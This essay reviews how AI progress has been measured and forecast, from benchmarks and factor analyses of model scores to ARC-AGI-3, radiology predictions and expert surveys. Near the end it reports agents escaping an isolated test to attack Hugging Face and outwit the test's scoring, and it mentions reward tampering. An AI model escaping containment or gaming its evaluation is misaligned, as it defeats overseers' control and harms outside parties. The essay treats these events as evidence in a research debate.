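
In 2017 the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and three colleagues compared how people and networks learn. One of their examples was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's network trained for about 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for about two. People can also take on a new goal immediately, such as finishing with the lowest possible score, whereas the network would have needed retraining. Lake and colleagues thought that people manage this because they build models of how things work, using some grasp of physics, causes and other people's minds, and combine familiar parts in new ways. A higher score after another thousand hours of training would not have shown that the network could do the same.

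The part about new goals is now much weaker, since a language model can take on a new goal from one sentence of instructions without any change to its weights. The part about practice is harder to settle. These models learn from far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, but that training happens once and prepares them for thousands of tasks, much as a childhood prepares someone to learn Frostbite in two hours. It therefore seems unfair to count all of it as practice for each new task.

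The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in the same year against inferring competence from performance. If a person labels a photograph "people playing Frisbee in the park", we can assume they know what shape a Frisbee is and that people don't eat Frisbees. A program that produced the same label in 2017 couldn't answer questions about either. People overestimated such programs by judging them as they would judge a person.

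Models that accept both pictures and text can now answer Brooks's questions easily, but his warning still applies because machines often have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people. VentureBeat's *frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index on models that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but couldn't reliably tell the time. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*, an issue of his newsletter, that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. In the same issue, he called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing.

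### Skill that developers can buy

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a fixed task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill by adding training data or built-in knowledge. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of practice. On this view, the fall in ImageNet error partly reflects the labelled photographs that the organisers supplied.

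Skill gained from huge amounts of training data can matter as much as any other skill to someone worried about AI's effects on the world. A program that learned to find software flaws from a billion examples is just as dangerous in the wrong hands as one that learned from ten. Chollet's measure matters most for tasks that nobody has spent money training a system to do, and there seem to be many of these. *large language models are general but not that general* describes how developers often have to prepare special data or build simulated settings for a model to practise in before it can handle a niche in finance or use a web browser.

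In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Deborah Raji and four colleagues objected to researchers treating ImageNet and the language tests in GLUE as measures of general progress in vision and language. Each was a limited collection, assembled partly from what was convenient. The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, from Sesame Street, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. Because no list of tasks can represent all tasks, Raji and her colleagues wanted benchmarks for particular, well-defined purposes, without claims of generality.

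That seems right about any single test. But people can still learn from many tests together, as psychologists do when they study abilities that no single questionnaire captures. If tests that different people built for different purposes consistently rank models in the same order, the choice of questions on one test can't be the whole explanation. The third claim is about whether tests agree in this way. General-purpose models made it possible to check, because the same model can take tests in mathematics, coding and reading.

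### Five models and three tests

The data for such a check are a table with one row for each model and one column for each test. Here is a small one with invented scores:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The usual method, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much as possible of the differences between the models. This is the first principal component:

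component = w₁ × maths + w₂ × coding + w₃ × reading, where w₁² + w₂² + w₃² = 1

Without the condition on the weights, simply choosing bigger weights would make the differences look bigger. In this table every pair of tests has the same correlation, 0.7, so the best weights are equal and the component ranks the models by their plain average.

The first component explains 80 percent of the variance in the scores. Squaring each score's distance from its test's mean of 50 and adding up the squares gives 1,000 for each test, or 3,000 in total. When each model's three scores are replaced with their average, the total is 2,400, which is 80 percent of 3,000. Models A and E contribute all of it, because their six scores are each 20 points from the mean (6 × 400 = 2,400). Models B, C and D average 50, so they contribute zero. If the three tests were unrelated and varied equally, the share would be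 about a third.

The 80 percent comes entirely from A, which is bad at everything, and E, which is good at everything. B, C and D have the same average but quite different strengths, so the component is useless for choosing among them. The first component can be large even when models with similar averages have very different strengths.

### What the studies of real models found

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues studied 29 language models on 27 tasks. They used factor analysis, a related method that allows for several underlying abilities, which may be correlated. They found three, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Together these explained 82 percent of the variance. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.56. Models with extra training in following instructions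 tended to do better at reasoning and worse at predicting words, so improving one ability may damage another. The sample was small for this method, the statistical fit was poor, and many of the 29 models were versions of the same few.

A year later, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got a simpler picture from 77 models and eight benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80 percent of the variance and the first three about 97 percent. They also used the components to make predictions. Simplified to one component, their model is

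ability = θ × ln(computation) + ν

ln(error / (1 − error)) = α − β × ability

Each family of models has its own θ and ν, because some developers get more ability out of the same computation, and each test has its own α and β. Ruan and colleagues fitted the model to systems weaker than GPT-3.5, and it accurately predicted the much stronger GPT-4's scores on tests of multi-step tasks. This is the most direct support for the third claim, because scores on simple tests predicted scores on quite different tests. GPT-4's results already existed, so this prediction wasn't a forecast, but Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted equations in advance so that they could be checked against later models.

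Several other groups found a dominant component. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports one across eight tests in Danish, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one across 156 models. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the largest share, from 19 models and five well-known tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports the smallest share in its 2025 essay *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

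| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% for three factors |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% for the first component |
| *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* | – | 8 | 75% for the first component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% for one factor |
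| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% for the first component |
| Epoch AI | – | Benchmarks from 2023 on | About half for the first component |

The shares depend heavily on which tests are included. Scores on five exams mostly about mathematics, science and programming will correlate more strongly than scores on a collection like Epoch's, which also includes video and computer use. Epoch also had to estimate many missing scores. So the fall from 80 or 90 percent to about half doesn't show that newer models are less general. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that five components still explained about 97 percent of the variance across 32 benchmarks, but these components didn't match clear subjects such as reasoning or coding, unlike those found by Ruan and colleagues.

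Later figures from Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* don't use components. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 would mean they put the models in the same order. The median is nearly as high for tests of different kinds as for tests of the same kind. Altogether, there is very strong evidence that a model that scores better on one test usually scores better on others.

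### Why a shared factor doesn't prove one ability

Big cities have more dentists, bus stops and theatres than small ones, so a table of these counts by city would have a large first component. But training more dentists wouldn't add any bus stops. The component describes differences between cities, and cities happen to grow in many ways at once.

An Epoch AI essay describes two possibilities for language models, "deep" and "contingent", that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that do everything.

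Later models score higher than earlier ones on almost any test, and Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations between tests. Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line to each test's scores over time and analysing only how far each model was above or below the line. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. So models that do well for their release date in mathematics also tend to do so in coding, and time explains only a small part of the pattern.

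He also found that the share was 92 percent among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and only 64 percent among four from September 2024 on, when models that write out long chains of reasoning appeared. He reads this as specialisation. Four models are far too few to establish it. He adds that after he removed the shared component, most pairs of tests had negative correlations, but that is largely arithmetic. If one takes away the common average of K equally variable tests, the remaining correlations must average

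−1 / (K − 1)

which is −0.25 for five tests, and he found −0.24. Which tests stay together is more informative. Competition mathematics and hard science questions did, and so did school arithmetic and programming.

Size is another candidate for the shared factor. Burnell and colleagues found that larger models scored higher on all three abilities in their study. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies is mostly a stand-in for the number of weights in the model. He built a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and his estimates predicted results on new tests better than Ruan and colleagues' method did. This correction is useful, but it doesn't rule out a general ability, since size may make models better at everything by improving that ability.

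The best evidence for the contingent world is the variation in scores that the first component doesn't explain. In Epoch's data, a model scores high on the second component if it is relatively good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this didn't also make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI doesn't consider this strong evidence, because the component is only borderline significant. Later impressions also support the contingent world. In December 2026, Mowshowitz judged in *AI #197* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways, which shouldn't happen if developers can only improve a single general ability.

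A cleaner test would check whether scores on a task unlike anything in the training data follow the general component. Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* explains that this is hard because outsiders don't know what the companies trained their models on, so they can't tell which tasks are new.

The contingent world only partly weakens the argument for urgency. If one recipe can teach a model any task developers collect data for, and they collect data for nearly everything, the model will have very broad abilities. Epoch AI expects that those abilities would then keep improving across the board as long as investment continues. This fits Karnofsky's hypothesis that a few widely applicable methods might be enough. But progress in the contingent world would be more expensive and easier to interrupt.

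### The rise of Epoch's index

Epoch combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In outline, it assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where each model has an ability and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope a. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. A model with an ability of 140 should score 50 percent, and one with 150 should score 88 percent. Models that took both an old test and a new one link the two, so Epoch can compare systems that never took the same test. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

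Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, shows the best model's score on the index rising 52 points, from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That is more than two and a half times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. When the index began, Epoch found that 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, so the index is related to something people care about more than exam scores.

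The rise shows that scores improved across a collection of 41 benchmarks, which is much broader evidence than anyone had in 2015 from ImageNet and Switchboard. It can't show whether ability is one thing, because the formula assumes that it is. Developers can still tune models to well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this makes the index too high for some models. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index, and some DeepMind researchers helped write it, but Epoch runs the index independently.

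### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests of how well a system copes with unfamiliar tasks. Its third test, ARC-AGI-3, is close to what Lake and colleagues had in mind with Frostbite. A model enters a simple game with no instructions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level of a game,

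score = (human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs ten times as many actions scores 1 percent. When the test appeared in March 2026, people had solved all 135 games, and no leading model reached 1 percent overall.

By July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 percent. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent. A model would get roughly that score if it solved every level with 26 percent more actions than the reference player. That player came second out of ten, so most people would also score below 100 percent. Within six months, models went from scoring almost nothing to playing fairly efficiently on a test that their critics had designed to be hard to prepare for. This is probably the strongest single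 piece of evidence that models' general ability has risen.

Astra also scored 99.9 percent on the same day. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the difference between the two scores to the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other harness uses OpenAI's own memory-management features.

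A harness, the software that runs a model during a test, can contain much of the intelligence that the test is supposed to measure. With a hand-built harness, an earlier Claude model scored 97.1 percent on a game the builders knew and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. A harness can also lower a model's score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same OpenAI model scores 7.8 percent when the harness discards its reasoning after every action, and 38.3 percent when the harness keeps the reasoning and summarises older material. Chollet responded by forbidding harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark and allowing general settings that every customer can use.

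That is a sensible rule, and nobody would test people by wiping their memory after each move. The 62.7 percent figure is better for comparing models from different companies because the conditions are the same. The higher score is also relevant to judging what a complete system can do, provided that the memory features are general. A 37-point difference from the surrounding software should make people careful about treating a score as a property of the model alone.

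It is also unclear how far the gains extend beyond this test. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used. Nobody has shown the same pattern for Astra, but it also came after the format was public.

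### Coding tests and finished software

Programming is a good place to look for gains outside the tests, because people can count what programmers produce. But one of its benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, is badly flawed. It tests whether models can fix real faults in software, and checks each repair automatically. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of the 138, or about one in six of all 500, had checks that reject correct repairs. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The flawed checks make scores too low and the exposure in training makes them too high, so the benchmark became a poor guide to how good the best models were and how fast they were improving.

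Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Jialu Yang measured output instead. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that they found AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly. The gains were smaller on measures closer to what other people use.

This doesn't show that the models were bad at programming, because someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and fix what breaks, and these steps can delay a release however quickly a model writes. The models may also be unable to do some of that work, and the figures can't distinguish between the two explanations. But the argument for urgency concerns what AI will do in the world, and a forecaster who assumed that finished software had increased as much as coding activity would have been wrong by a factor of up to six.

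## How the forecasts of those years turned out

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton used the success of image recognition to predict the future of radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. At a machine learning conference in Toronto, he compared them to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down yet. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. According to a fuller quotation in Inside Story, an Australian magazine, he thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, by 2021. He allowed that it might take until 2026: "It might be ten years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

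The economist Joshua Gans was there and found the argument compelling. He recalls that neither Richard Sutton nor Yoshua Bengio, who were on stage with Hinton, objected. Looking back, Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would read scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on what networks could learn to recognise, but the advice also depended on how hospitals work.

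### Radiologists and self-driving cars

The advice was wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10 percent in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers were advertising 7,469 posts in May 2026. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives a lower average for 2025, $520,000, which is 48 percent more than in 2015, though much of that rise probably only matched inflation. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, and Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026) gives a figure of 1,241 for 2026, nearly all filled.

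Specialist training takes five or six years. If American hospitals had immediately followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, they would now lack roughly the last five graduating classes, or some 6,000 radiologists, when they already can't fill their posts.

His prediction about reading scans is harder to judge, because "do better than radiologists" could refer to one disease or to the whole job. For single diseases it came true quickly. In 2017 the network CheXNet, trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By early 2026 American regulators had authorised about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, around three quarters of them for radiology, according to El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo*.

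But most of these programs look for one finding in one type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to get through a day. Works in Progress adds that a program's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at hospitals that didn't supply its training data. This is the distribution shift that ObjectNet exposed in ordinary photographs. Developers also tend to leave blurred pictures and doubtful diagnoses out of the training data, so the programs do best on the easiest cases, which doctors already diagnose well. On this evidence, Hinton was right about some narrow tasks but wrong about scan reading as a whole.

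Even before deep learning, software for spotting breast cancer had done well in trials and then disappointed in clinics. American regulators approved it in 1998, after the trials, and by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74 percent of mammograms. When researchers compared clinics in ordinary practice, those with the software performed 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancer than those without it.

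Radiologists' use of AI is still patchy. One estimate from 2024 is that 48 percent of them used it at all. In a 2025 survey, only 19 percent of those who had started trying or using it reported a high degree of success.

Hinton now calls his prediction "way early". He gives two reasons in a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). The first is that cheaper and faster reading led hospitals to order more scans, so they did not need fewer radiologists. The second is that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. One reader of the Works in Progress article objected that this figure counts meals, teaching and hands-on procedures as working time, so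 the share is probably higher for a typical radiologist who reads scans.

Law and insurance rules also protect radiologists' jobs. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that software makes alone. The growth in the number of radiologists is therefore weak evidence about what AI can do, but much better evidence that benchmark results don't reliably predict what will happen to a profession.

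In Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026), the radiologist Andrew Moriarity compares medical AI to early self-driving cars, which needed more people to run them than ordinary cars did. Forecasts for self-driving cars were also too early. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls. No Tesla had done so by then, but driverless cars now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so Musk was right about the general direction.

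### Thirty-two milestones

The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers provides a broader check because it covered 32 specific tasks for AI. For each task, respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that the task was feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

Outsiders can't see what a laboratory could do if it tried, so Levermore (2023) counted a task as done only if developers had publicly shown a system doing it by February 2023. He compared these results with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey, which gave laboratories the extra year the definition allows. By his count, AI had done 10 of the tasks, and the experts had expected about 9.

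He also calculated a Brier score:

Brier score = the average, over all tasks, of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if AI did the task and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Giving 10 percent to a task adds 0.01 to the sum if AI fails and 0.81 if it succeeds. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if all their dates had been one and a half times as far away, and 0.29 if the dates had been one and a half times closer, so their timing was about right overall.

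The experts were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. Giving every task the same probability of 28 percent (9 out of 32) would have scored 0.22, almost as well as they did. This comparison is a little unfair to the experts, because Levermore rounded many of their probabilities down.

In June 2023 the writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, applied a different rule. He compared the year in which AI first did each task with the year for which the experts had given a 50 percent chance. Sorting his dates gives:

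| Position in June 2023 | Number | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Done four or five years early | 6 | Transcribing accented speech, writing simple Python programs, showing a filmed scene from a new angle, explaining moves in a game, two kinds of open-ended question |
| Done within a year of the forecast | 5 | Poker, a school history essay, grouping unfamiliar objects, sorting long lists, simple factual questions |
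| Overdue | 5 | Telephone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, Atari games after 20 minutes' practice, folding laundry |
| Due in 2023, not done | 1 | Translating as well as a fluent amateur |
| Not yet due, not done | 15 | Various |

Alexander counts six early and six late, so he must have treated some near misses differently. Other judges would also change the table. Levermore did not think AI could write the history essay yet, and *Atari early* counts as early an Atari task that both Levermore and Alexander list as undone. The verdict on translation seems strict, at least for news, since in 2018 it already took professional translators to show that people still translated better.

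By the end of 2026, the 50 percent dates had passed for 28 of the 32 tasks. Alexander's table listed 17 of these as not yet done, and any that AI still can't do have taken longer than forecast.

The experts' biggest misses were in mathematics, where they expected far slower progress. They forecast that AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, in 2051, and prove theorems good enough for top journals in 2066. In July 2026 several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Hurtling through 2026*. That contest is for school pupils, so the result doesn't strictly settle the Putnam forecast, but it makes 2051 look decades too late. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) discusses a large collection of mathematical manuscripts by an OpenAI model, which the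 company released in October. Mathematicians will need time to check them all. In November Mowshowitz reported a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If it holds, a later forecast would also look much too late, because in 2023 researchers put the solution of such a famous problem 27 years away, although the 2026 proof also had a human author.

The 2016 panel's good overall timing may have been partly luck. When AI Impacts asked researchers the same questions in the summer of 2022, their answers were much worse. Alexander counts nine tasks that AI did before the new panel's dates and none that it did late. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of being done so soon. It predicted that AI would succeed at poker in 2027, though a program had already beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed and did five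 of the tasks, which the panel had expected to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that people choose a distance that sounds reasonable, such as five years for something fairly hard, whatever the year is. Between the two surveys, their dates would have moved six years later if people always named the same distance, and not at all if they always named the same date. The median shift was three years. Alexander's explanation fits the record well. The distances people usually named in 2016 happened to end at about the time language models arrived.

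### When researchers expect high-level machine intelligence

AI Impacts has also asked about high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In some surveys it asked other respondents a question that sounds nearly the same, which was when machines could take over every occupation. The table shows when the combined forecast reaches 50 percent.

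| Answers collected | Researchers | Published at | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Two conferences | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | The same two conferences | 2060 | 2164 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | Six conferences and journals | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | The same six | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures up to 2023 come from Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) originally gave 2059 as the 2022 figure, before small corrections to the data. AI Impacts published the fourth survey only in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives its results.

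The forecast date for machines able to do every task hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts described the timeline as about eight years shorter, but six of those years had passed between the surveys, so the date was only about two years earlier. The large shift came between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. The 2016 respondents, who all knew about the gains in speech and image recognition, had expected human-level machines in 45 years, and general-purpose language models changed the forecast much more than those gains had.

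The wider sample in 2023 could in principle explain part of the shift, but Grace and colleagues found that the additional conferences made no notable difference. How the question is asked matters far more. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year for a 50 percent chance gave answers that came to 17 years, while the answers of those asked for probabilities in fixed years implied 34. The surveys' forecasts for automating every occupation have also consistently been more than fifty years later than those for automating every task, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain this gap.

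A single year therefore suggests far more agreement than exists. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends a summary that combines both questions and gives a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues doesn't belong in the series because it used an easier definition.

The newest figures were also old when they appeared, because respondents had answered in December 2024. Only about 10 percent of the people invited replied, and employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 researchers about a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 percent thought such a system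 already existed, and another 24 percent expected one within two years. The sample is small and the standard is lower than AI Impacts', so the poll doesn't show that the 2042 date has moved.

### The slow forecasts

In 2012, Robin Hanson estimated that AI had at least a century to go at current rates. Nobody can score that estimate before 2112, but it was conditional on the old pace, and the pace changed. If AI had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human level in the previous twenty years, then at the same rate it would have covered only another 3.5 to 7 percent from 2012 to 2026. The change from naming dog breeds to writing software and proving theorems seems larger than that. His estimate could still turn out right if some missing ability proves extremely difficult, but it looks like a poor description of the years since 2012.

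Some forecasts of slow progress look right so far. None of the 80 AAAI fellows who replied to Oren Etzioni's 2016 survey expected superintelligence within ten years, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*. Those ten years are over, and only 5.9 percent of the researchers in the October 2026 poll thought superintelligence existed. The fellows' longer forecasts can't be judged yet.

Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars can't be scored because it has no date, but his remark that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively now looks wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of an isolated test and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored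 and to outwit it. In 2016 Karnofsky had mentioned a closely related problem, a system that tampers with its own reward, as something researchers could already study. People who had spent the intervening decade on such problems were better prepared to investigate the attack, though Ng could fairly reply that these agents weren't the evil superintelligence he had in mind.

### Karnofsky's 10 percent

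Holden Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI runs until 2036, and even then the outcome will settle less than one might hope. Compare him with someone who gave 1 percent. If transformative AI arrives in time, the event will have been ten times as likely on Karnofsky's estimate:

0.10 / 0.01 = 10

If it doesn't arrive, the result will favour the sceptic only slightly:

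0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

So if such AI failed to arrive, that would hardly count against him, and judging the estimate means looking at what happens in the meantime. AI that ran whole research programmes without people, or did most of the jobs of 2016 at about the cost of hiring someone, would meet his definition. Steady growth in the range of work that AI does reliably would support his estimate, while clear signs of the obstacles he couldn't find in 2016, such as abilities that don't improve however much data and computation developers add, would weaken it.

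His definition mostly concerns what AI could do, so a program that fails when it is used at another hospital counts against his forecast, but a law that requires a doctor to read every scan does not. Researchers' forecasts have since moved towards his, or past it. In 2023 they gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, a harder standard than the one he set.

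### The argument in 2026

Dario Amodei, one of Karnofsky's three main advisers in 2016, now leads Anthropic. On 12 September 2026 he published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slower development of the most advanced AI and for independent evaluators to help test it. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. The essay is separate from an open letter with a similar title, "Pacing the Frontier".

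One of the main pieces of evidence that people now use to argue for urgency is the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. They no longer rely on speech or image recognition. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a trend in which task length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that it was doubling in a little over four months. Task length is a closer measure of useful work than top-5 error. But the paper is wrong to read the trend as AI becoming "three times more capable each year", because a task that takes three times as long isn't necessarily three times as hard.

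Another concern is that AI will speed up its own development. In the late summer of 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, though AI systems could not yet improve themselves repeatedly. A year later Amodei wrote that this "is starting to happen across the industry". Outsiders can't easily check such a claim because most of the evidence is inside the companies.

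The Hugging Face attack is direct evidence that control can fail, whatever the pace of progress, because the test's designers didn't ask for it or notice it in time. In 2015, test scores were evidence only that AI was improving quickly, and the danger of losing control was theoretical. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, describes people who expected disaster as losing the argument for most of the previous two years, until this incident and similar ones at other companies.

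The conclusion has changed as well. In 2016 Karnofsky and others wanted more people to start safety research. Amodei wants companies to slow down, which is a much greater sacrifice and so needs stronger support. AI researchers broadly accept the older conclusion. The share who wanted more safety research rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 69 percent in 2022 and 72 percent in December 2024. But when AI Impacts asked in 2024 what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. They answered before the events of 2026, which may have changed some of their views.

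Some researchers doubt the technical forecast behind the call to slow down. Field and colleagues found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. In the October 2026 poll, 52 percent said human-level AI still needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 19 percent thought current methods were enough. Academics may know less about the newest systems, and company researchers may be too impressed by their own, so the disagreement is hard to settle by asking who is better informed.

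Donald Trump objects for a different reason. He rejected Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban the development of superintelligence because he wanted America to lead the AI race, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). This argument about rivals could hold even if the danger is real, but it would be much weaker if other countries agreed to slow down too.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Amodei asks for too little. He puts the chance of human extinction at about a half. He thinks the companies exaggerate how much they depend on each other's agreement, and that any of them could stop on its own.
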